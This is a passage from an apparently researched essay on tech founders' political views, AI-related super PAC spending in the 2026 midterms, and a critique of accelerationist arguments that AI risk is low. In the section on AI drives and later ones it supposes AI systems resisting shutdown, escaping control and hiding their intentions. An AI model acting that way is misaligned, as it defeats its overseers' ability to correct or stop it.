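Founders were the only one of these groups in which most people wanted redistribution without tight regulation. Some people call this mixture "liberaltarian" (Gelfand, 2020, *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'*). It differs from ordinary libertarianism, since only 23.5 per cent of founders wanted a government that provides nothing but defence and policing.

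Oddly, 43.8 per cent of Democrats in the public agreed with that libertarian statement. Some of them may agree with almost any statement, which would make founders look less libertarian by comparison than they are. Making respondents choose one of the four combinations avoids this problem. On that question, 79 per cent of founders chose one of the options without tight regulation, compared with 40 per cent of Democrats in the public.

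### Testing predisposition against self-interest

Founders have a financial reason to oppose regulation, because it often costs their companies money. Broockman and colleagues argue that founders' predispositions also matter, meaning underlying values that last through adulthood and influence a person's views on many policies. The researchers think that the technology industry attracts people with particular predispositions, that such people do well in it, and that working in it may strengthen the predispositions they share.

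The study linked each area of policy to a different predisposition. Founders scored low on authoritarianism, which should make them liberal on social issues. They were cosmopolitan, which should make them favour trade and immigration. They also had little racial resentment, and earlier research had found that such people tended to support redistribution. Their high opinion of markets and entrepreneurs should make them wary of regulation.

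To separate this last predisposition from self-interest, the researchers asked a random half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93 per cent thought Uber's increases were fair and 96 per cent thought the florists' were. Among the public, 61 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans thought the florists' increases were unfair.

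The founders had nothing to gain from higher flower prices, so loyalty to their own industry can't explain their answers. But they ran businesses that set prices, and may have wanted all businesses, including their own, to be free to do so. They may also have known more economics than the public. And thinking a price is fair is not quite the same as opposing a law against charging it.

In another experiment, people rated how much they agreed that government regulation does more harm than good. Some read a version about regulation of business in general, and others read one about regulation of a named industry. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 4, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

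| Regulation of | Founders | Democratic donors | Democrats in the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business in general | 2.61 | 1.67 | 2.58 |
| The technology industry | 2.89 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| The financial industry | 2.11 | 1.35 | 2.38 |
| The pharmaceutical industry | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.48 |

Naming the technology industry raised founders' agreement by 0.28 points and Democratic donors' agreement by 0.46 points. The effect on founders should have been unusually large if they were mainly protecting themselves, so Broockman and colleagues conclude that founders were not answering only with their own industry in mind.

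The other rows support their argument less well. Founders objected to regulation of banks and drug companies less than ordinary Democrats did, whereas a general dislike of regulation would predict that they objected more. The public's tendency to agree with statements may again have inflated its scores, but if so, comparing founders with the public is not much use either way.

In a third comparison, which did not use agree-or-disagree questions, people said whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease for three technology products (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three other industries (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). On a scale where 0 means an increase and 1 a decrease, founders averaged 0.28 for the other industries, compared with 0.20 for Democrats and Democratic donors combined. For the technology products, founders averaged 0.35 and the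 Democratic group 0.25. Founders were more opposed to regulation by a similar margin in both cases, as would be expected if they were generally predisposed against it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

These averages also show that the founders' opposition was moderate. Leaving regulation unchanged would score 0.5, so an average of 0.35 means that founders asked for more regulation of these technology products more often than less. They opposed regulation only in comparison with Democrats, who wanted much more of it.

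### Students who had not yet founded anything

If predispositions lead people into the technology industry, those predispositions should be visible before people have companies to protect. In March 2018, Broockman and colleagues surveyed computer science and biology students at Stanford University, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. Among the computer science students, 57 per cent chose redistribution without tight regulation, about the same share as among founders, compared with 39 per cent of the biology students. The computer science students also resembled founders in their views on the prices of Uber rides and flowers.

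On labour unions, however, the computer science students resembled other Democrats. Founders' dislike of unions may therefore come from their experience or self-interest as employers. Founders were nearly as likely to want weaker unions in the public sector (72 per cent) as in the private sector (76 per cent), although public-sector unions have little effect on their companies. This suggests that a practical complaint about unions can grow into a more general view of them.

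Broockman and colleagues compared the students by field of study but not by career plans, and some of the computer science students may already have hoped to start companies. The researchers accept this possibility, but point out that it would not explain why the students sided with florists or wanted higher taxes on the wealthy.

Together, these tests are good evidence that founders also oppose regulation that doesn't threaten the technology industry. They don't show whether predisposition causes founders' opposition to regulation or, if it does, how much of it. Broockman told Gelfand he was sure that self-interest explained at least some of the founders' views.

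### What this implies for AI

In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, Gregory Ferenstein, one of the researchers, draws on interviews with dozens of founders and traces all these views to "a radical optimism in the future". Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, told him that most people in Silicon Valley were long-term optimists, though they accepted there could be a bad 20 years. In the survey, 80 per cent of founders put economic growth ahead of policies that would ensure equality but slow growth.

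Ferenstein may well be right, but the published analysis doesn't test his explanation. The researchers didn't build a scale of technology optimism to compare with views on regulation, and someone can put growth first without believing that technology does more good than harm. If optimism does lead founders to oppose regulation, they differ from the public in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey, where seeing benefits in AI was only weakly related to whether people wanted it regulated.

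The question closest to AI in the 2017 survey was about self-driving cars. We can't infer from the results how dangerous founders think AI is, because someone can oppose AI rules and still fear a catastrophe.

The survey may better indicate what kind of safeguards founders would accept. Founders preferred that private organisations run publicly funded social programmes, and tended to disagree that the government runs such programmes well, so they might accept private auditors, or limits that companies agree among themselves, more readily than a new regulator.

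Nobody seems to have published a later survey that asks a broad sample of founders, investors or chief executives how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. The nearest recent survey, Fehlinger's (2026) *Pioneering VC Survey*, is about investment. It covered venture capitalists from North America, Europe and elsewhere between September 2025 and February 2026. Over 90 per cent saw major investment opportunities in responsible AI infrastructure, such as tools for checking and governing AI systems. About half expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised money, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*.

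An investor can see a market for safety tools without fearing a catastrophe. The organisations that ran the survey promote responsible technology, so investors who care about it were probably more likely to answer.

### The move toward the Republican Party

In 2017, Broockman and colleagues expected rich founders to pull the Democratic Party toward their view of regulation. Some of the most prominent technology leaders instead moved to the Republicans. By July 2024, Marc Andreessen, Elon Musk and the entrepreneur David Sacks were among the major donors backing Trump, according to Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024). Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, called Trump the right choice for "little tech", according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

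Most people in the industry did not follow the technology leaders who moved to the right. Workers at Meta, Alphabet and Apple gave overwhelmingly to Democratic candidates in 2024, according to the Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics*. Riccardi (2025) reports in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* that almost seven in ten people in Silicon Valley voted against Trump. Whether ordinary founders' politics changed is less clear, because nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 survey.

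Some writers explain the move by self-interest. The Foundation for American Innovation comments that "venture capitalists are still capitalists". Krugman, in *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats*, thinks a major factor may have been that the Biden administration moved from uncritical support for technology to regulation. Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right* adds that taxes and regulation mattered more to companies after the 2022 technology downturn. Horowitz himself cited a Democratic proposal to tax unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner hasn't sold.

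Horowitz also described the choice as one of principle. RealClearPolling's *What's Driving Support for Trump Among Some Silicon Valley Elites* quotes his written statement that the firm would support any candidate in favour of "an optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose any who wanted to "choke off important technologies". This rule seems to reflect technology optimism, but a firm that invests in technology would support much the same candidates out of self-interest, so its choices can't show which motive was stronger.

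The tax proposal is more informative. Most founders in 2017 were willing to pay higher taxes on large incomes, which is hard to explain by self-interest. If investors then changed parties over a tax on their holdings, either they differ from founders or their willingness to pay more tax had a limit. A venture capitalist may own shares in dozens of companies, while a founder usually has just one, though the two groups often appear together as "tech elites".

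The technology industry has not aligned itself with either party. Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023) argued that the industry fitted poorly with both and would have to exert political influence from outside party structures. The AI committees in the 2026 midterm elections did roughly this, as the two largest networks each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

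### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

These committees are super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. The table summarises the main groups, based on *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) and *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

| Group | Main funders | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
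| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation under one national standard | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, won a close race in Florida and many safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to a linked nonprofit), its chief executive Dario Amodei and some of its researchers | Stronger safeguards and binding rules for leading AI companies | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
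| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make money from the AI industry a liability for politicians | All 11 of their targets lost |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections, but that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. A committee backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on state elections in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

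In this election, some technology money supported regulation, and the side that wanted more regulation outspent its opponents. By one count that Gage cites, AI-focused committees had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Opponents of strict rules spent $27.9 million of this, and groups in favour of safeguards or hostile to the industry spent $44.4 million, or 61 per cent. Sataua gives a total of $79 million from a different tracker.

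The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher rejected both camps and promised to regulate the companies anyway, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

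After that, the committees became more cautious. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis. Campaign finance observers told him that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. The group had just over $20 million left at the end.

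Spending on safe seats makes a political committee's record look better than it is. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political spending network, which other technology committees took as a model. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

The largest AI-related spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 to 46.7 per cent. In Florida's 25th district, the two big networks opposed each other again, but each backed the party many people might not expect. Leading the Future backed the Democrat, who won, and Public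 First spent over three times as much on the Republican.

### What voters were judging

These results are weak evidence of what voters think about AI regulation, and even weaker evidence of what they think about AI catastrophe. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many of the losing Republicans would probably have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements. Gage gives the same warning about the 11 defeats that the groups most hostile to the industry can point to. According to Fortune (2026), the industry's advertisements in the Illinois primaries in March seldom mentioned AI.

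Voters judged one AI question directly when they opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But they may have been objecting to noise and higher electricity bills rather than to the risk of losing control of AI. In an exit poll that Gage cites, AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56 per cent of voters, but the question's wording makes it impossible to separate the two.

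### Profit and conviction among the donors

Self-interest could explain the donations on both sides. AI attracted 64.5 per cent of all American venture investment by value in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the National Venture Capital Association. Investors with that much at stake would prefer one national standard to many different state laws. But rules can also protect a company from competitors. *For AI, the Worm Has Turned*, by the investment firm Tusk Ventures, advises founders to seek standards that ideally only their product meets, "creating a regulatory moat".

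An explanation that fits both support for regulation and opposition to it doesn't predict much. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products to similar customers, yet Anthropic funded one side and OpenAI's president funded the other. Different convictions would explain this more simply, and Amodei's warnings and Andreessen's manifesto show how much some of the donors disagree. The 2017 survey also makes it plausible that some investors sincerely think regulation does harm.

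Employees' donations are better evidence of conviction. Dream NYC, a committee allied with Public First, received money from staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Gage. The OpenAI employees were therefore helping the side that their company's president was paying to defeat. Many of them presumably own shares in OpenAI, so strict regulation could cost them money too. But the donors were few and self-selected, so their donations don't show what most AI workers want.

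Brockman's case shows why a donation against regulation is a poor measure of how dangerous someone thinks AI is. He and his wife gave $25 million to a network that campaigns for light regulation. Four weeks after the election, he and Altman proposed their limits on superintelligence, so it would have been wrong to infer from his donation that he considered superintelligence safe. The two positions are compatible, since he may want AI companies to set the limits together and Congress to keep other rules few and uniform.

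## What do accelerationists argue about AI risk, and do the arguments hold?

Accelerationists' essays are a better guide than campaign donations to how dangerous the writers think AI is, because they give reasons readers can test. Some of those reasons justify caution about particular ways of preventing an AI catastrophe, but they do not show that one is unlikely.

### Land, e/acc and Andreessen

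Accelerationism is older than the dispute about AI. Starting in the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism and technology as a single runaway process that people could not control and should not resist. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* reports that Land has written about the "disintegration of the human species" once AI improves enough. In Mother Jones, Ali Breland traces today's movement to Land, who has far-right views, but notes that its current proponents distance themselves from him.

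The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022. He is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the company Extropic. E/acc was hostile to worry about AI from the start. In a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that the founders had bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible.

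Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, discussed five common fears about AI and accepted only one, that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will misuse it. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he defined accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". The manifesto says that a campaign against technology and life has gone by several names, including "existential risk". It also lists Land and Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

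### Denying the risk, accepting it or welcoming successors

People who oppose slowing AI down may expect very different outcomes. Some, like Andreessen, deny that AI could wipe out humanity. Others think it could, but consider the benefits worth the risk or doubt that slowing down would help. Amodei is not an accelerationist, but he also builds advanced AI despite fearing a catastrophe. A few people would welcome machines as humanity's successors, so they might expect humans to disappear and not consider it a catastrophe.

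Among accelerationists, only those who deny the risk necessarily think it is low. A survey asking whether people want faster AI development would group them with the other accelerationists. A question about worry might not help much more, because people who look forward to machine successors may not be worried.

Verdon seems to belong in two of these groups. Truthdig quotes him as giving an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI) a "zero or near zero probability". But Beff Jezos also writes in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. According to Truthdig, e/acc aims to minimise existential risk to life as a whole, and Verdon thinks future life may be entirely technological. Life in this sense would survive if thriving machines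 replaced people, so his near-zero figure may not be an estimate of the chance of human extinction.

Accelerationists make two main arguments that AI risk is low, one about past panics and one about AI's lack of drives. Their arguments about delay, regulation and foreign rivals concern what people should do about AI, and could persuade even someone who thinks the risk is high.

### Past panics about technology

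Andreessen points out that people also panicked about electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. His argument is roughly this:

1. Every important new technology has caused a panic that it would destroy society or the world.
2. Those panics turned out to be wrong.
3. The fear of AI is another such panic.
4. So the fear of AI is probably wrong too.

Andreessen himself weakens the second premise by conceding that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic can start from a legitimate concern. He can still conclude that people are probably exaggerating the danger of AI, but not that there is none.

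Andreessen's evidence is also one-sided, because he relies on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about technology. In margin notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology, and where the archive lists those people. If 90 of 100 past alarms were false and an archive included only those 90, its readers would think that alarms are always false. But a new alarm would still have a one in ten chance of being accurate, which is far too high to ignore when the alarm is about extinction.

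AI may also be too different from earlier technologies for their record to be reassuring. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, list four features likely to make AI transformative. It has uses in nearly every industry, as electricity does, it replaces thinking as well as physical work, it can make decisions and act on them, and it might be able to improve itself. Cars and radios lack the last three features, which matter most for loss of control.

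Andreessen treats AI as exceptional when he discusses its benefits. He thinks it is probably more important than electricity and microchips, and expects it to become "the control layer for everything in the world". If he is right, the history of less powerful technologies is a poor guide to AI's dangers. Past panics are a good reason to examine warnings about AI sceptically, but doing so requires looking at AI itself.

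### AI has no drives

Andreessen's other argument for a low risk does concern AI itself:

1. Living things have goals, such as survival, because evolution gave them those goals.
2. AI is not alive. It is mathematics and code that people build, own and control.
3. So AI has no goals of its own.
4. Something without goals won't decide to kill anybody.

Marc Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, and says AI will no more come to life than a toaster will. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from the venture capital firm Point Nine, objects that he makes a remarkable number of questionable assumptions in one short sentence.

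The main mistake is in the step from the second premise to the third. Evolution can produce goal-directed behaviour, but so can engineers. A chess program isn't alive and presumably wants nothing, yet it reliably chooses moves that lead to winning, and it will take an opponent's queen if that helps. A more capable system could similarly resist being turned off, even without feelings or hatred of people, because being off would prevent it from finishing its task.

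Andreessen could reply that a chess program only pursues goals that people gave it. But people can specify a goal badly, and training can produce a system that pursues something slightly different from what its makers intended. His statement that people control AI doesn't support his case either, because the dispute is about whether they can keep control of much more capable systems.

Jacobs also notices that Andreessen describes AI tutors as infinitely patient and compassionate but later insists that AI is just code. Andreessen may mean that the tutors will behave as if they were patient, which is reasonable. But then AI could also behave as if it were hostile, and its lack of real drives would not protect anyone.

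Andreessen also complains that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis and can't say what would prove them wrong. The complaint is fair, and researchers can partly answer it by testing whether AI systems deceive their users, avoid monitoring or resist shutdown. But anyone who thinks these tests are worth running accepts that the results could support the fear of AI, and no result could do so if that fear were a category error.

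These replies show that AI could turn on people without being alive, but not that it will or how likely that is. Even if Andreessen were right about drives, people could still misuse AI, and he agrees that it will make it easier for bad people to do bad things.

### The lives that delay would cost

In the manifesto, Andreessen says AI could prevent many deaths from car crashes, pandemics and other common causes. He argues that slowing it down would therefore cost lives, and he calls those deaths "a form of murder".

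Deaths from delay are a real cost, but a delay might also save lives by making a catastrophe less likely. A rough calculation shows how the two compare. About 8 billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that each year of delay costs 6 million lives. The delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the probability of human extinction by more than

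6 million / 8,000 million = 0.00075,

or 0.075 percentage points. For example, if a year of extra safety work lowered the probability from 5 to 4.9 per cent, it would save an expected 8 million lives (0.001 × 8 billion) at a cost of 6 million.

The table shows the smallest reduction that would justify a delay under different assumptions.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Reduction needed for a one-year delay | Reduction needed for a ten-year delay |
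|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points | 0.75 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 percentage points | 3.75 percentage points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points | 7.5 percentage points |

Longer delays are much harder to justify. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to reduce the probability of extinction by at least 3.75 percentage points to be justified. On this calculation, someone who puts the total risk at 2 per cent would have to reject the proposal, while someone who puts it at 20 per cent might well accept it.

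The calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Economists study the same trade-off more formally in growth models of existential risk.

A delay could also cause fewer deaths than Andreessen assumes. Fortune's (2023) response to the manifesto asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. The novelist Robin Sloan repeats a common observation that existing models would keep businesses and researchers busy for decades even if nobody developed new ones. A pause on more powerful models would delay only the treatments that depend on them.

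The argument is stronger if delay doesn't make AI safer. If careful companies paused and reckless ones caught up, the probability of extinction might rise from 5 to 5.1 per cent. That increase would add an expected 8 million deaths to the 6 million caused by slower progress. People who accept the risk and those who want to reduce it may therefore agree on how large it is, and disagree only about whether delay would reduce it.

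Andreessen's conclusion also follows if the risk is tiny, because a delay can't remove 0.075 percentage points from a risk of 0.01 per cent. But he would need good grounds for such a low estimate, and his appeals to past panics and AI's lack of drives don't provide them. Calling delay "murder" adds nothing to the argument, since regulators who require safety trials also delay drugs that would have saved lives, and few people would call them murderers.

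### Regulation and concentrated power

Andreessen argues against AI regulation by comparing it to Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" supported the ban because they thought alcohol was ruining society, while "bootleggers" profited from selling it illegally. In his comparison, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out start-ups and makers of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and gives banking as an example. Reformers wanted to break up the largest banks after the 2008 financial crisis, but he says the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was followed by those banks growing much larger. He expects regulation to create a similar cartel in AI.

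This worry is reasonable, and Tusk Ventures' advice to founders to seek a "regulatory moat" shows that some investors hope to profit from rules. But the 2026 campaigns are some evidence against it, since the president of OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, helped pay for the side that wanted light regulation.

More importantly, the argument has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. Andreessen himself says that bootleggers exploit the Baptists even when the Baptists are right. If they are right about extinction, safety might justify a less competitive market. Lawmakers could also reduce the harm to competition by exempting small companies. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests limits on very large computing facilities that would leave smaller projects alone.

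Beff Jezos, one of the founders of e/acc, also argues that an economy is too complex and chaotic for central planners to control, that they rely on crude models of it, and that corruption at the top undermines the whole system. He thinks competition between many different approaches works better, and cites Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In his summary of the theorem, a population's average fitness changes faster when its members differ more in fitness.

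Natural selection works this way because unsuccessful members die out and the others survive. Markets can eliminate bad restaurants or software in the same way. But this kind of learning is dangerous if a single failure could kill everyone. Suppose each independent attempt to build superintelligence had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. With ten attempts, the chance of extinction would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. With 100, it would be about 63 per cent.

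Accelerationists respond that many good AI systems would keep a bad one under control. Truthdig compares this to the claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. This defense might work against hacking, because defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. It seems less likely to work against an engineered virus, which might spread around the world before anyone could produce a vaccine. Systems built in similar ways might also fail together. O'Neill and colleagues find accelerationists' faith in markets even more worrying than their faith in technology, because competition and profit reward speed more than safety.

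### A rival country will build it anyway

Andreessen considers Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all. He says the Chinese government wants to use AI to control its population and to spread that system abroad. He thinks China would take the lead if the United States slowed down, so he wants American and other Western companies to develop AI as fast as they can.

At most, this argument counts against the United States slowing down alone. An agreement that slowed both countries would leave the American lead intact, provided each could check that the other was complying. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, the guest wants companies to develop devices to verify compliance. He also thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before inviting China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress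 would slow China's too. If he is right, the United States would lose less of its lead than Andreessen fears, even if it slowed down alone.

The argument also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it. If an American or Chinese system escaped human control, it could harm people regardless of which country built it, and neither country would gain anything from winning the race. The less likely someone thinks such an escape is, the stronger their reason to race, but a belief that it is very unlikely again needs separate evidence.

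Andreessen's plan also calls for no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, which makes a lasting American lead harder to achieve because Chinese companies could use the best American open-source models. He says AI will be everywhere, like air. He can reasonably prefer that to a Chinese monopoly, but the hostile governments he worries about would also have access to it.

### The appeal to thermodynamics

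Verdon's argument from physics relies on dissipative adaptation, a theory by the physicist Jeremy England. It concerns matter that receives energy from an outside source, such as a pond in sunlight. Energy that can do useful work is called free energy, and dissipation turns it into waste heat. In outline, Beff Jezos argues as follows:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more free energy and dissipate it.
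2. Life does this well, and intelligent life and competitive economies do it better.
3. So the universe favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
4. People should help to bring about what the universe favours.
5. So people should speed up technology, and AI above all.

The physics does not support the third step. The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's mathematics but objects to what e/acc makes of it. England starts from a result that compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards:

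probability of reverse process / probability of forward process = e^(−ΔS),

where ΔS is the entropy, roughly speaking disorder, that the process adds to its surroundings (in units of Boltzmann's constant). Billiard balls that roll to a stop heat the table slightly. The chance that this heat will flow back and set them rolling in reverse is so small that nobody will ever see it happen.

England extends this to compare two possible outcomes of a process. Their relative likelihood depends on how close each outcome is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the process could reverse, how much energy it dissipates on average, and how consistent that dissipation is. Greater dissipation therefore makes an outcome more likely only if the other three factors are equal.

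The essay gives several examples in which they aren't. If an invisible barrier sealed off a tree and its soil but let sunlight in, nearly all the sunlight would eventually become heat whether the tree lived or died, so the theory gives no reason to expect the tree to survive. It would probably die and rot. Mercury receives roughly as much solar energy in total as Earth does, yet has no life. The universe as a whole doesn't meet the theory's conditions, because as far as anyone knows, it has no outside source of energy.

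The fourth step would fail even if the physics were right, because a description of how matter behaves does not imply that people should want it to behave that way. High infant mortality was also natural for most of human history, as the essay points out, and people were right to fight it. Similarly, the fact that a forest fire dissipates the energy in wood much faster than living trees do is not a reason to start one.

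The growth of intelligence would not need a movement's help if it really were as unavoidable as gravity. If people can prevent it, Verdon also needs to explain why they shouldn't.

Verdon could fill the gap by adding that more intelligence and consciousness in the universe would be good. His notes suggest that he believes this, and it is a respectable view. But his argument would then rest on that value alone, with no support from thermodynamics. People could share the value and still want to go slowly, for fear that a careless start would produce machines that were intelligent but felt nothing. Verdon replies that conscious machines would outcompete such "zombies" as machines evolved, but he offers no evidence that consciousness gives machines any advantage.

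### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin shares much of the accelerationists' optimism but still thinks AI is dangerous. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argues that technology is amazing and that delaying it is very harmful, but that AI is fundamentally different and deserves unique care. Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a response to Andreessen's manifesto.

ForkLog reports that Buterin calls his feelings about techno-optimism warm but nuanced. To show the harm delay could do, he uses a chart of life expectancy in different countries. Life expectancy fell during the world wars, the 1918 influenza pandemic and China's Great Leap Forward, but advances in areas such as food and medicine have more than made up for those declines. So Buterin shares Andreessen's view of the past but does not conclude that AI must be safe.

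He calls his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for "defensive", but Unchained notes that he also lets it stand for "decentralized" or "differential". People would prioritize technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as secure software and better ways to detect and block infections, rather than speeding up everything. Andreessen also wants AI for cyberdefence and biological defence, so the two agree on many projects. They differ over whether general acceleration is safe while those defences are incomplete.

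Buterin proposes decentralisation as an answer to the fear of concentrated power. He criticises both accelerationists and their opponents for plans that would give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He would worry about either a world government that controlled AI or a single company that won the race to build it. The physicist Michael Nielsen finds that Buterin's essay combines many ideas that people usually think are in tension (Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*). Buterin's view also resembles Danaher's modest optimism, in which good outcomes depend on human choices.

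The main difficulty with d/acc is that defences often come late. People reduced smog and acid rain only after living with them for years. If people could not recover from the first serious failure of a superintelligent system, they would have no time to develop defences afterwards. It is also hard to predict which technologies will help defenders more than attackers, since both can use a tool that finds weaknesses in software. d/acc is therefore a better answer to misuse and accidents that people can survive than to a sudden loss of control.

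### Positions in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, according to Bitcoinist, Buterin proposed an emergency measure that would cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI threatened to get out of control. No authority could let one device keep running without letting all the others run too, so a government or company could not easily exempt its own machines. Buterin admits that it would be hard to persuade the whole world to adopt the plan.

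Buterin still doesn't want to slow AI down immediately. In December 2025, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres, Buterin replied that governments and engineers should build a "pause button" for later, according to Stocktwits. This would avoid most of the harm of delay if the danger never came. But it would work only if people recognised the danger in time and agreed to act, and a capable AI system might hide its intentions until it was too late.

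Andreessen has shown no clear sign of changing his mind. In January 2026, his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), re-released podcast episodes about both of his 2023 essays. The summary of one, a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), still describes fears of existential catastrophe as misplaced. The conversations date from 2023, so the re-releases show what the firm still promotes, but not how Andreessen would respond to current evidence.

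Verdon argued for speeding up AI in an interview with Adams and Hoffman (2024), *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*. He debated Buterin in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), an episode a16z posted that April. They discussed whether people can or should steer AI progress, and who benefits from open-source systems. The episode notes on a16z crypto list thermodynamics among the topics, so Verdon's argument from physics was still part of the debate four years after he launched e/acc.

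## How does accelerationism differ from the public's technology optimism?

Accelerationism is a set of connected beliefs about technology, markets and government. Most technology optimists among the public just have a good opinion of technology, alongside many unrelated opinions.

| | Accelerationism | The public's technology optimism |
|---|---|---|
| How tightly the beliefs hang together | Tightly, because a few premises support most of the conclusions | Loosely |
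| Markets and government | Markets should direct technology, with few rules | No particular view, and most people want rules for AI |
| AI catastrophe | Usually a stated position, though not always that the risk is low | No particular view |
| What people do about it | Write, campaign, invest and donate | Probably little beyond using the technology |

### Converse's idea of constraint

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) used "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. For example, he thought an American who opposed expanding Social Security, the public pension system, would probably also oppose nationalising industries and taxing high incomes much more heavily.

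Converse compared candidates for the United States Congress in 1958 with a national sample of the public. Both groups answered similar questions about issues such as employment, housing and foreign aid. The table shows the average strength of the link between two answers, from 0 (no link) to 1 (the strongest possible), ignoring its direction.

| Link between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
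| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

A candidate's view on a domestic issue predicted their view on a foreign one (0.25) slightly better than a voter's view on one domestic issue predicted their view on another (0.23).

Converse thought that logic explained little about why people hold certain beliefs together. He thought a few people combine ideas into a package, and others learn from them which ideas go together, often without learning why. His example is the Shakers, a religious sect who lived plainly and withdrew from the world. Visitors who knew similar sects expected them to hate new technology, but the Shakers prized it and built an early washing machine.

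Converse's figures probably exaggerate how disorganised the public's opinions are. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, note that simple correlations can underestimate constraint, and that constraint may have grown since the 1950s. But they also cite a 2019 estimate that only about 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold political opinions constrained in this sense.

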